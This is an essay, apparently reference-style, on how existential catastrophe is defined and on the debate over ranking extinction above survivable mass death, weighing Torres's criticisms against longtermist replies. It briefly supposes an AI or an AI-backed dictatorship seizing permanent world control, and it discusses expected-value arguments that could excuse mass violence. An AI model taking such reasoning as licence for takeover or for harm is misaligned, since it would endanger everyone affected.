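# Extinction-First Priorities and the Weight of Mass Catastrophes That Humanity Survives

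## What separates an existential catastrophe from other mass catastrophes

Existential risk is the danger that humanity dies out, or that it survives but permanently loses most of its future potential. People who study it worry about nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence, among other things. Some of them rank these dangers mainly by the threat to the very long future, and only secondarily by expected deaths. On this extinction-first ranking, a disaster that kills billions of people but leaves the survivors able to rebuild can count for far less than one that kills everyone. Critics object that this treats enormous suffering as minor. The disagreement is partly moral, partly factual (whether a shattered civilisation would recover) and partly about vocabulary, because the field's main terms sound as if they rank disasters by size, but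 they don't.

### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before it, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He believed that the difference between the 99% war and the 100% war was "very much greater", though he thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war.

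Judged by deaths alone, the step from peace to a war that kills 99% of people is far worse than the step from 99% to 100%. With about eight billion people alive, the first step kills some 7.9 billion and the second kills the remaining 80 million. Parfit considered the second step worse because it would also end humanity's possible future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is a few thousand years old. If the whole of that possible history were a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second.

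He expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would object to the loss of all future happiness. Others care little about that total but a great deal about science, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would agree because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in later centuries. So someone can accept the comparison without being a utilitarian, but only if they care about what happens long after everyone now alive is dead.

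The comparison also depends on what happens to the surviving 1%. Parfit did not explicitly claim that they would rebuild, but his argument needs a similar assumption. If the survivors died out, or remained subsistence farmers forever, the 99% war would already have destroyed most of what the 100% war destroys. When the philosopher David Thorstad retells the comparison in *High risk, low reward*, he adds the assumption that recovery takes centuries. He also notes that some of Parfit's followers have concluded from it that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important.

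### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Even "extinction" is broader than what people fear. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will eventually end whatever anyone does, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the worry has to be about premature extinction. It also would not be a disaster in itself if our descendants evolved into another species, or left the Earth and flourished elsewhere.

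An existential catastrophe is either premature extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. The idea goes back to Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity. Victims can recover from or cope with "endurable" harms, while "terminal" harms kill them or cripple them for good. A stolen car is a personal, endurable harm, and a fatal car crash is a personal, terminal one. At the local level, a recession is endurable and a genocide is terminal. Bostrom gave the thinning of the ozone layer as an example of a global, endurable harm. He used the term "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal, whose outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

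Some terrible things land in the endurable box. Bostrom put a conventional world war there, along with a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, on the ground that humanity could eventually recover from both. He added that such events would be extremely horrible, that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and that for a persecuted people they could well be terminal. (In the same paper he described even the worst wars and plagues of the past as "mere ripples" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole.)

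The definition has changed little since. Bostrom's 2013 revision referred to "premature" extinction and the destruction of humanity's potential "for desirable future development". In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) shortened the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and explicitly excluded "new dark ages", even though they would be terrible. Ord sorts the cases by the kind of world that gets locked in: one without humans, one without civilisation, or one whose civilisation is intact but in a terrible form.

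These definitions all require permanence, and none specifies a death toll. A war that kills four billion people is not an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuild and the long-run future is about as good as it would have been otherwise. A tyranny that came to power without killing anyone could be one if nobody could ever remove it and it left most people's lives bleak for as long as humanity lasted.

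Ord takes this idea further in a passage that the research group Convergence Analysis quotes in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. He argues that if humanity could one day do vastly better than it does now, then permanently freezing civilisation in its present state, for example by giving up all further technological progress, would also be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, which does harm even though nobody suffers that day. This leads to the uncomfortable result that a world that stays as pleasant as today's forever counts as an existential catastrophe, while four billion deaths followed by a recovery do not. The result follows from measuring a loss against what the future could have been instead of against the present.

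Ord deliberately left vague how much of humanity's potential must be lost for a catastrophe to count as existential. He required that the greater part be gone and very little remain, and he allowed for cases with some remote chance of recovery. Greaves would accept a cut-off of losing 90% of the future's value, or 50%. Under any of these thresholds, some permanent damage is not existential. A disaster that made every later century a tenth worse than it would have been would change humanity's trajectory, possibly by a huge amount, without being existential.

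### Global catastrophic risk

Some people use "global catastrophic risk" only for catastrophes less severe than existential ones, while others use it more broadly. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, whose wording Convergence Analysis also quotes, loosely defined it as any risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale, which includes extinction and much else. Nick Beckstead's *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015) reports that some professionals in the field reserve the term for events that kill a substantial fraction of the world's population but stop short of extinction. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy quotes two conversations from 2013 that show an even wider range of uses. Seth Baum, who directed a research institute on the subject, said that many people use the phrase much as Bostrom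 uses "existential risk", while some definitions include events like the Second World War. Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had encountered uses broad enough to include financial crises.

Open Philanthropy used its own definition, which Beckstead, who worked there, repeated in 2015. It covers risks that could "change the very long-term trajectory of humanity in a less favorable direction", from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to extinction. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and a pandemic qualifies because history might never get back on course. The threshold is lower than Bostrom's or Ord's because the change need not destroy most of the future's value, but all three definitions measure nearly the same thing.

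Beckstead dropped both terms in his own argument because whether an event fits either one depends on long-run consequences that are very hard to predict. He wrote instead about "level 1" events, which involve hundreds of millions of deaths, and "level 2" events, which involve extinction. An observer can tell these apart at the time. Similarly, "mass catastrophe" means an event that kills hundreds of millions or billions of people without directly causing extinction, whatever happens afterwards.

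The labels cut across one another, as five cases make plain. (A nuclear winter is the period of cold and failed harvests that could follow a nuclear war, if smoke from burning cities blocked the sunlight for years.)

| Case | Existential catastrophe? | Global catastrophe, judged by harm? | Global catastrophe, judged by long-run trajectory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills half of humanity | The death toll does not settle it | Yes | The death toll does not settle it |
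| A nuclear winter, then full recovery | No | Yes | No |
| A nuclear winter, then permanent stagnation | Yes, if most of humanity's potential is gone | Yes | Yes |
| A stable world dictatorship | Yes, if it is permanent and bad enough; nobody need die | Yes on the loose definition, no on those that require mass death | Yes, if it lasts |
| Premature extinction | Yes | Yes, though some writers keep the term for disasters with survivors | Yes |

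The pandemic has no verdict in two columns because its description covers only the deaths. It kills half of humanity, a larger share than the Black Death, which killed between 17% and 45% of the world's people on the estimates that Beckstead cites, so there is no precedent to settle what would follow. The two nuclear winters could be identical for decades, with the same cities burning and the same people starving. They differ only once one group of survivors recovers and the other never does.

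The answers in the second row also depend on "full recovery" more than it may seem. An industrial civilisation could return with crueller institutions than before, or with less concern for outsiders. If those changes lasted, the "no" in the last column would become a "yes", and in a bad enough case the "no" in the first column would too.

### Why the label often has to wait

Nobody living through the scenario in the second or third row of that table could say with confidence which of the two it was. The problem is greatest for *ex post* definitions, which classify a catastrophe by what actually happens in the end. Suppose, as Greaves does, that a totalitarian regime uses AI to take over the world and looks certain to last. People at the time would call this an existential catastrophe. If the regime fell after forty years, they would have been wrong, but they could not have known for sure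 until it fell.

An *ex post* definition also has odder consequences. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes who meets whom and which children are later born. If one of those children founded a permanent world dictatorship a century later, the act of helping would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this strange but not obviously harmful, since nobody could have foreseen the catastrophe or had reason to spend money preventing it.

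The alternative is to judge an event by its effect on the expected value of the future, meaning the average over all the ways things might go, each weighted by its probability. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential risk and existential hope*, proposed a definition of this kind, and Greaves has refined it. Let L(C) be the expected value lost if event C happens, and L(X) the expected value lost if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe when

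L(C) > α × L(X),

where α is the large fraction, 50% or 90% or thereabouts, that sets the threshold.

This definition lets us classify a catastrophe when it happens, though not always as people expect. Suppose a nuclear winter has an 80% chance of full recovery and a 20% chance of a permanent collapse nearly as bad as extinction. The expected loss to the long-run future is about 20% of L(X), well under either threshold, so the nuclear winter is not an existential catastrophe. On an *ex post* definition, there is a one-in-five chance that it is. Under either definition, the expected loss of a fifth of humanity's whole future is immense.

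Secrecy can also delay knowledge of an existential catastrophe. In a case that Greaves names "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship has used AI to make its rule permanent, and only its inner circle knows. Everyone else reasonably keeps hoping and organising a resistance, perhaps for ever. It seems right to date the catastrophe to the takeover, even if the truth comes out later. Greaves leans towards a version of the definition based only on what an event causes, because it gives this result. Ord dates slow disasters in a similar way. With climate change, the existential catastrophe would come at the point of no return, even if the worst effects arrived long afterwards.

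We can still speak of existential *risk* beforehand, because a risk needs only a probability. The Cuban Missile Crisis plausibly carried some existential risk, though it ended without a war. Bostrom even counts the first atomic test, because some people worried at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which later turned out to be physically impossible. Similarly, a nuclear war can pose an existential risk although most of the ways it could go would not be existential catastrophes. Much confusion comes from thinking that calling nuclear war an existential risk means denying that humanity would avoid an existential catastrophe in most of these cases.

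### Maxipok

Bostrom turned the category into practical advice, under the name Maxipok. The rule is to make an "okay outcome" as likely as possible, and Bostrom counted every outcome as okay unless it involved an existential disaster. He based the rule on how much such a disaster would destroy. He wrote that Maxipok is "at best" a rule of thumb, and that there are clearly moral aims other than preventing a terminal global disaster. The rule applies when someone acts out of concern for humankind as a whole. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* later restated the rule with that limit built in, opening with "When pursuing the impartial good". So it is meant for, say, a donor who wants to do the most good and gives everyone's interests equal weight, not for a parent deciding what to do for a sick child.

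It also differs from a rule of pure caution such as maximin, the principle of choosing the act with the best worst case. Maximin would be useless here because no act can bring the chance of extinction to zero, so the worst case is always extinction. Bostrom joked that people who followed maximin might as well start partying as if there were no tomorrow.

Maxipok uses "okay" in a technical and jarring sense. Peace counts as an okay outcome, but so does Parfit's war that kills 99% of people, provided that the survivors rebuild and keep most of humanity's potential. Maxipok therefore gives a reason to prevent that war only insofar as it might lead to extinction or some other permanent loss. The weight of the 7.9 billion deaths themselves has to come from the other moral aims that Bostrom allows alongside the rule.

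## The charge that mass death is treated as a minor matter

Critics doubt that those other moral aims keep much weight once someone accepts the ranking. The best known is Émile Torres, an intellectual historian who once wrote a book defending longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Torres now thinks longtermism may be the most dangerous secular belief system in the world. In 2021, writing as Phil Torres, they made their case in a short book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*, and in two essays, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* in Current Affairs and *Against longtermism* in Aeon.

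Four complaints run through these works: the language is callous, ranking extinction far above catastrophes that humanity survives is wrong, the ranking leads people to neglect those now alive, and somebody could use it to justify atrocities. Someone can accept one of these complaints without accepting the others, though readers often treat them as one. For example, a person can think extinction is far worse than a collapse from which humanity recovers and still find Bostrom's wording callous.

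### The passages in context

Bostrom's line about ripples comes from a discussion of how people learn to live with danger. He listed kinds of disaster that have happened many times, including earthquakes, epidemics, industrial accidents and the two world wars, and argued that trial and error has shaped our attitudes to them. Trial and error can't work for extinction, so intuitions formed on survivable disasters are a poor guide to it. He then remarked that these events were tragic for the people immediately affected, but that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

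Bostrom's reasons were that the disasters did not determine the long-term fate of the species and that they "haven't significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness". The first is arguable, and his point about trial and error depends only on it. The second is much harder to accept. Torres puts civilian deaths in the Second World War at 40 million. Losses on that scale look insignificant only when compared with something like all the suffering there has ever been, and Bostrom gave neither a comparison nor an estimate.

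The other disputed line is from a later paper of Bostrom's, *The Future of Humanity*. He had just described two catastrophes that humanity would probably survive: an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States, and a pandemic that killed 95% of people or more but missed a few groups in quarantine. From the perspective of humanity as a whole, he wrote, a breakdown of global civilisation is a potentially recoverable setback, "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". (The phrase plays on Neil Armstrong's words on the Moon.)

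In the next sentence Bostrom called an existential catastrophe "qualitatively distinct" from a "mere" collapse, putting "mere" in quotation marks, but added that "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". In a note to that sentence he asked how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than an event that killed 99% of people and allowed eventual recovery. He answered only that this "requires a theory of value", so the paper leaves open how much the difference in kind should matter. Torres quotes the line about the massacre in both essays but omits the sentence that follows it.

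### Callous language

That omission is one of the main complaints in Avital Balwit's *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*. Balwit, then a researcher at the institute that Bostrom directed, argued that his view gives existential catastrophes even more importance without reducing the importance of non-existential ones. Torres replied in *A Harmful Idea*, which reproduces much of Balwit's text with comments in between. Torres wrote that in Bostrom's work as a whole, the notion of "unimaginably bad" does "virtually zero work", whereas existential risk and Maxipok do a great deal.

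Torres is right that Maxipok gives no weight to deaths as such. But this is an objection to Bostrom's priorities, and it doesn't justify the clipped quotation. The whole passage makes clear that Bostrom thinks the collapse of civilisation is dreadful, as does the 2002 paper, where he warns about the word "endurable".

The ripples passage is harder to defend, because its missing context makes it worse. In an online discussion of Torres's mini-book, one reader argued that some things are bigger than others, and that calling something smaller doesn't make it unimportant. That is true, but "mere ripples" is not a neutral way of saying "smaller", and the text that follows the pun about a massacre doesn't change the fact that it is a pun.

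Some longtermists concede more than Balwit does. They accept that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom are right and that his early writing was too fond of contrarian framings, but they think that Ord's *The Precipice* and later work by Greaves and others avoid the same problems. On the language alone, this seems about right. The charge applies to particular sentences by Bostrom, but not to everyone who ranks extinction first. Ord, for example, took care to call a new dark age terrible.

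### A mistaken ranking

In Aeon, Torres imagined a climate catastrophe that cuts the human population by 75% for two thousand years. On a cosmic view, they wrote, this would be like a 90-year-old man having stubbed his toe when he was two. The comparison is Torres's, not Bostrom's, but it does not exaggerate the proportions. If humanity's future lasts a trillion years, two thousand years correspond to about six seconds of a 90-year life.

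The comparison is also chilling because the people who die in the catastrophe get nothing from humanity's recovery. The toddler, by contrast, grew into the old man and had a long life in which to forget the toe.

Someone who ranks extinction first can accept all of this when comparing Parfit's two wars, since a war that kills everyone also kills each person who would have died in the smaller one. The difficulty starts when saving people from a likely disaster competes with slightly lowering the chance of extinction. In Current Affairs, Torres took an example from Greaves and William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources). Suppose that 10¹⁴ people are still to come. Cutting the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point then saves

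10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶

lives in expectation, which makes it worth as much as saving a million people. Torres pictured the two philosophers in front of a pair of buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that produces the tiny reduction in risk, and concluded that they would have to toss a coin.

Torres finds this absurd because they think a death is a different kind of event from a birth that never happens. The death of a best friend is a terrible loss, but "Jack", who could have been born twenty years ago, has lost nothing, because he never existed. In a passage that Torres quotes, Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher whose work helped to inspire effective altruism, had noted that Bostrom asks readers to make the same assumption, that a life's value doesn't depend on whether it already exists. It follows that, for lives of the same quality and length, a death destroys no more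 value than a failure to conceive a child.

Balwit answered with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth discovers that they are sterile. Those who wanted children would grieve, but Balwit thinks it would also be bad that eventually nobody would be around to listen to music or laugh at a joke. Torres replied that this would not make the situation any worse. Neither offers much further argument. Torres acknowledges that views on which only actual people count have well-known problems, and Balwit thinks that all theories about the value of populations have highly counterintuitive conclusions. Both seem to be right, so neither side can refute the other just by finding its conclusion strange, and the charge that the ranking is wrong remains open.

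However, Torres makes Bostrom sound more categorical than he was. Both essays quote him as writing that "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk. Balwit pointed out that the sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", and that Bostrom is not even a consequentialist (someone who judges acts only by their results). Torres responded that the target was the view, not Bostrom. That is a fair target, but omitting the condition still changes the claim. Balwit's correction also has limits, because Bostrom partly endorsed the same conclusion himself. In the 2002 paper, he called it "arguable" that reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration" for anyone acting out of concern for humankind as a whole.

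Other defenders argue that the ranking does not depend on its most provocative premises. Like Parfit, they think that people who are not utilitarians can still put preventing extinction first, and they note that Ord also appeals to obligations to the past and to virtue. They add that the case does not require tiny probabilities or Bostrom's vast numbers of simulated minds. Trillions of people could live on Earth alone. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and some of his allies think that good policies could lower existential risk by between 1% and 10%.

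These replies considerably weaken Torres's argument from the two buttons, since a large reduction in risk is very different from a bet on a millionth of a percentage point, but they do little to answer somebody who gives no weight to people who might never exist. It is also somewhat unclear whom Torres is attacking. In the discussion of the mini-book, Torres named the target as "Bostromism", a combination of total utilitarianism and transhumanism, the hope of radically enhancing human beings through technology. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* makes a similar complaint about Torres's later work, which groups longtermism with transhumanism and several other movements. It argues that Torres tends to write as if anyone who holds one of these beliefs holds them all. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI and have no interest in transhumanism.

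### Neglect of people now alive

According to Torres, longtermism implies that "we ought not to worry much" about disasters that pose no direct existential risk. Bostrom didn't write that, but he did warn in the 2002 paper that moral action tends to be diverted into "feel-good projects", and that existential risks are especially likely to be neglected because they cause no suffering at present. In a later passage he wrote that altruism is too scarce for us to "fritter it away" on such projects. In *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), Singer called this "harsh language" to use about donations that help the global poor or reduce animal suffering.

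The criticism carries some weight coming from Singer, who does not object to comparing charities by how much good they do. But Bostrom's recommendation was again conditional. He wrote that if existential safety achieves many orders of magnitude more expected good than the alternatives, then we would do well to focus on it. Singer and Torres supplied the examples of poverty and animal suffering, which are natural ones because anyone who accepts the condition will conclude that nearly every other charity does far less expected good.

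Balwit answered that longtermists are asking how to do the most good "on the margin", not how the whole world should spend its money. By her figures, longtermist causes had received roughly $200 million a year, while philanthropists alone gave $5 billion to $9 billion for work on climate change and the world spent about $60 billion on ice cream. Someone can support heavy spending on a problem and still give the next dollar to another. Balwit added that almost all longtermists would want society to spend much more on climate change than it did, and that some of their own projects, such as preventing pandemics and securing food supplies, would also help people in smaller disasters.

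This is a good reply to the accusation of indifference, which Torres denies having made. But if a health charity can save a life for $5,000, then $200 million a year could still save 40,000 people annually, even though the sum is small compared with spending on ice cream. Balwit acknowledges this. She describes such choices as painful and says that any serious attempt to help people involves them, including work on climate change while others go hungry.

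The marginal defence also depends on few funders adopting the ranking. A donor with a few million dollars can rely on governments to pay for hospitals and famine relief, but a government that adopted the same priorities could not rely on anyone else to do so. In *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, a conversation with Robinson, Torres claimed that longtermist ideas were gaining ground in the American and British governments and at the United Nations. Balwit's reasoning does limit the spending somewhat, because existential risk becomes less neglected as more money goes into reducing it. But it sets no figure at which the spending should stop, and Balwit reports that longtermists disagree about how much would be ideal.

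A passage in Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis shows the tension between theory and practice. Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal", because people in rich countries innovate and produce more and so do more to shape the future. Balwit replied that Beckstead regarded the lives themselves as equally valuable, and that other things are not equal, since donations go further in poor countries. She also noted that he was donating part of his graduate student income to global poverty charities when he wrote the passage. Torres was not persuaded, and argued that a theory which implies that we should kill babies has gone wrong, even if it comes with practical reasons never to do it.

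Torres is right that the theoretical conclusion is revealing. Once effects on the far future dominate, the weight given in practice to a drowning or starving person's life depends partly on what that person might later contribute, and many people will find that intolerable whatever its practical consequences. But this conclusion isn't evidence of actual neglect. Torres's evidence of neglect is mostly remarks by wealthy technologists about climate change and an impression that effective altruists were moving away from global poverty. Balwit responds that members of Giving What We Can, the pledge organisation that Beckstead joined, had given more than $240 million to charities, mainly in lower-income countries. Neither author's evidence shows what these people would have done with their money if they had never heard of existential risk.

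### A licence for grave harm

Torres's most serious accusation is that longtermism has "all the ideological ingredients needed to justify a genocidal catastrophe" if the wrong politician or lone fanatic takes it seriously. The mini-book illustrates this with an example from Olle Häggström's *Here Be Dragons*. There is a one-in-a-million chance that someone in Germany will build a weapon that destroys humanity, and the question is whether a longtermist would kill everyone in the country to prevent it.

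If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, a one-in-a-million chance of losing them amounts to an expected loss of 100 million lives. Germany has about 84 million people, so on this crude calculation, a nuclear attack that killed all of them would come out ahead if it removed that risk. The obvious objection is that a nuclear attack in the middle of Europe would carry dangers of its own. If it raised the chance of extinction by even one in a million, the same calculation would rule it out. But that result would depend mainly on the added extinction risk, and with a larger estimate of future lives, the 84 million deaths would scarcely affect the answer.

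Bostrom never proposed anything like this, but he defended the use of force. In the 2002 paper he imagined that a laboratory had developed advanced nanotechnology, and self-replicating machines able to destroy the biosphere would be much easier to build than any defence against them. States that refused to regulate the technology would first face pressure to join a coalition. If that failed, Bostrom argued, a pre-emptive strike on a sovereign nation would be "a responsibility that must not be abrogated", even if the nation had not yet used violence. He required that the strike be no larger than necessary, and suggested that compensating the people of the attacked country might be appropriate.

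In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres describes this as an endorsement of pre-emptive violence to ensure that we create a posthuman civilisation. That is inaccurate, because Bostrom's stated purpose was to prevent the destruction of humankind. However, he justified the strike by a high probability of existential catastrophe, and his definition of that term includes a permanent failure to develop technological civilisation. Nothing in the passage suggests that he had stagnation in mind, but a reader looking to justify violence could use the definition to defend strikes that the example does not support.

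Balwit replies by citing what she calls limiting conditions. Longtermists, including Bostrom, have warned against acting on expected value alone. They have written about "fanaticism", the tendency of very large stakes to outweigh everything else in a calculation, and about moral uncertainty, which favours actions that look acceptable on several ethical views. Leading organisations publish advice against doing harm for good ends. She adds that Häggström himself supports longtermism and resents Torres's use of his example, and that people who spend their careers trying to prevent nuclear war and bioweapons attacks are not careless about killing.

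The point about character doesn't answer the worry that somebody else could get hold of the idea. The limiting conditions are a better answer, and they show that a thoughtful longtermist has reasons to refuse the attack on Germany. But those reasons come from rights, from doubts about extreme calculations, or from humility about one's own moral theory, and a person could drop them and keep the ranking. Balwit treats it as an open question whether longtermism is more prone to such misuse than other ideologies.

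Others object that this problem is not specific to longtermism. Consequentialists have always had to explain why they wouldn't kill one innocent person to save five, and many longtermists are not consequentialists. Both points are correct, but the size of the stakes still matters. In an ordinary emergency, the number of lives at risk limits the harm that saving them could justify, whereas a future of 10¹⁴ people or more raises that limit far above the present population of the Earth. Singer raised a similar concern in a passage that Torres quotes, writing that the longtermist lens can provide "a rationale for doing almost anything" to improve our odds of surviving long enough to spread beyond Earth.

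Cremer and Kemp (2024), who study existential risk themselves, raise a less dramatic version of the worry. They describe "response risk", the danger that the field will recommend measures that do humanity more harm than good, and they think this danger is currently high. Such harm would require only a mistaken estimate and somebody with the power to act on it, not a fanatic. Their proposed safeguards include stating openly which moral and empirical assumptions go into a risk analysis, adopting better methods from disaster research and climate science, and bringing a wider range of approaches into the field, all of which are compatible with ranking extinction first.

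## The argument for putting extinction first, and its premises

Cremer and Kemp's request for openly stated assumptions is easy to meet here, because the argument for the extinction-first ranking is short:

1. A future life counts for as much as a present life of the same length and quality.
2. Bringing good lives into existence has value.
3. The future could contain a vast number of good lives.
4. Extinction would prevent all of them.
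5. Other catastrophes, even ones that kill billions of people, would usually leave that future almost intact.
6. We should choose whatever has the highest expected value.

A very small cut in the risk of extinction can therefore be worth more than a large cut in the risk of a catastrophe that humanity survives. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* explicitly states the first two premises as simplifying assumptions that one could relax.

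Most of the dispute about mass catastrophes is about the fifth premise. The others only establish that the long-run future matters enormously, so anything that damages it does too. Suppose that 10¹⁴ people are still to come, and that a nuclear war would make the future just 1% less valuable. That loss would be equivalent to a trillion lives, over a hundred times the number of people now alive. So somebody who accepts the rest of the argument can't rank the war far below extinction without knowing whether the survivors would rebuild, and what sort of world they would build. That is largely a factual question, on which people with identical moral views can disagree. Objections to the other premises are in one way more fundamental, because they challenge the weight of the far future altogether.

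### Whether future lives count

Economists often discount future benefits by a fixed percentage each year. Part of this discount reflects uncertainty or growing wealth, but part is "pure time preference", the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later. At a pure rate of 1% a year, a life lived a thousand years from now counts for about a twenty-thousandth of a life today, and the argument for putting extinction first fails.

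In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) assume a zero rate of pure time preference, as almost all moral philosophers do, and concede that even a modest positive rate would defeat their case. Economists are more divided. In a survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% of those with expertise on the subject agreed with a zero rate. The philosophers' position seems stronger, because it is hard to see why a person's date of birth should affect how much their suffering matters.

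The second premise is much more contentious. Torres's point that "Jack" lost nothing by never existing fits "person-affecting" views, on which one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Someone who holds such a view will regard Parfit's 99% war as nearly as bad as his 100% war.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that extinction may not be extremely bad on these views, so they turn to a different example, in which an artificial superintelligence or a dictator who controls one takes over the world. A large population might exist with or without the takeover, and we could still affect how well its members lived. This reply supports giving priority to preventing permanently bad futures, but on these views extinction is still no worse than the deaths it involves.

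They also argue that objections of this kind can have implausible implications for climate policy. Most of the expected harm from climate change falls on people not yet born, and climate policy changes which people those will be. If only people who would exist anyway had claims on us, the welfare of later generations would give us little reason to cut emissions. "Wide" person-affecting views avoid this by comparing populations of the same size even when their members differ. But someone who holds a wide view can think it bad for future generations to have worse lives without thinking it bad for there to be no future generations, so the climate example doesn't establish the second premise.

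Hardly anyone disputes that extinction would end the human future. Bostrom considers whether another intelligent species might evolve during the billion or so years that the Earth stays habitable, but he thinks this is far from certain, and such a species might not have the qualities we value.

### How large the future has to be

Bostrom arrives at 10¹⁶ future lives by supposing that Earth could support a population of a billion for a billion years. Greaves and MacAskill consider a much wider range. They expect 10¹⁴ lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, but the number could reach 10⁴⁵ if humanity settles the Milky Way and most of its members are conscious computer programs. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, because even a small chance of one of the enormous futures accounts for most of the average.

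The choice of estimate matters when they compare ways to spend money. Malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. On the main estimate, spending $100 on detecting asteroids, preparing for pandemics or making AI safe does vastly more expected good than that. With only 10¹⁴ future lives, asteroid detection saves 0.00003 lives per $100 and pandemic preparation saves 0.02, both fewer than the nets. Only AI safety still does better than the nets, saving the equivalent of 100 lives per $100.

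That last figure assumes that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill call these guesses conservative but admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for them. The argument therefore doesn't need fantastically large numbers of digital minds, but without them it depends heavily on a single example.

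### What we can justify to each person

Contractualists object to adding up benefits across people. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if it fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, and we compare their objections one at a time. A hundred people's headaches therefore never outweigh one person's death.

Emma Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, applies this to small risks. In her main example, 100 million people each have a 0.005% chance of developing a fatal disease, which a cheap pill would prevent. Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment would almost certainly cure him. We can't afford both. The pill would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but it improves each person's prospects only slightly, whereas Arthur will die without his treatment. If we compare prospects person by person,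 we should treat Arthur.

A contractualist might look at outcomes instead. If the 100 million risks are independent, roughly 5,000 people will die without the pill, and each of them has as strong a complaint as Arthur, even though nobody knows yet who they are. Curran accepts this reasoning for independent risks. But an asteroid either hits or misses, so the people it threatens live or die together. If the disease worked like that, either all 100 million people would die or none would. Each person's complaint of death would then be discounted by 99.995%, and Arthur would come first again.

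This seems to forbid too much. If a volcano had a 0.05% chance of killing all ten million people in a city, a government would seemingly have to leave the city unprotected in order to pay for one dying patient's treatment. Curran agrees that this would be hard to accept, and gives two replies. The first is that a government running many such projects can be confident that some of them will save lives, so it can justify the programme as a whole. The second is that we know evacuation plans and earthquake-proof buildings work when disaster strikes. The uncertainty is mostly about whether it will strike, and over a long enough period it probably will, but with the far future the main doubt is whether our efforts have any effect at all.

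These answers only partly succeed. Curran acknowledges that a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives still produces weaker individual complaints than that of a patient who will certainly die. She also allows that largely giving up on the far future may be too great a loss to accept. Greaves and MacAskill raise a similar worry with the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. Enlisting barely improved any other individual's prospects, yet it may well have been a duty. They concede that this differs from leaving identifiable people to die.

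Contractualism doesn't obviously put mass catastrophes first, either. A nuclear war also threatens a great many people at once, so each of them would have only a weak claim to a project that made it very slightly less likely. Curran's argument favours reliable help for people in serious need over small reductions in either kind of risk. She also assumes, in longtermists' favour, that future people have the same kind of complaints as the living and that their number is fixed. But extinction would change that number, and people who never exist seem even less able to complain.

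### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Even people who are willing to add up benefits may balk at maximising expected value. Suppose we can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, but if we take it, the thousand will die and almost certainly no one will be saved. Greaves and MacAskill, who give this example, consider this problem one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

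They reply that the alternatives are also unattractive. Beckstead and Teruji Thomas constructed a series of gambles that starts with a sure benefit and ends with a long shot. Each gamble offers a slightly lower chance than the one before, but a far bigger prize. Anyone who prefers the sure benefit to the long shot, and whose preferences are consistent, must at some point refuse a slightly lower chance no matter how much bigger the prize is, which looks excessively timid.

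Besides, the probabilities may not be so tiny. On the guesses above, spending $1 billion on AI safety has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. People sensibly wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive, which carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death. This is a good answer for a government, but a donor who gives $10,000 has only about a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting a catastrophe, and Greaves and MacAskill are less confident about that case.

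### Thorstad's model

Thorstad grants the moral premises, including expected value, but disputes the assumption that the future is large in expectation. Many people who rank extinction first also think the risk of it is high. According to *High risk, low reward*, those two beliefs are in tension.

In the simplest version of the model, every century that humanity survives is worth v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. Let V be the expected value of everything from now on. With probability 1 − r, humanity survives this century, gains v, and then faces the same prospects as before. So

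V = (1 − r)(v + V), and therefore V = v(1 − r)/r.

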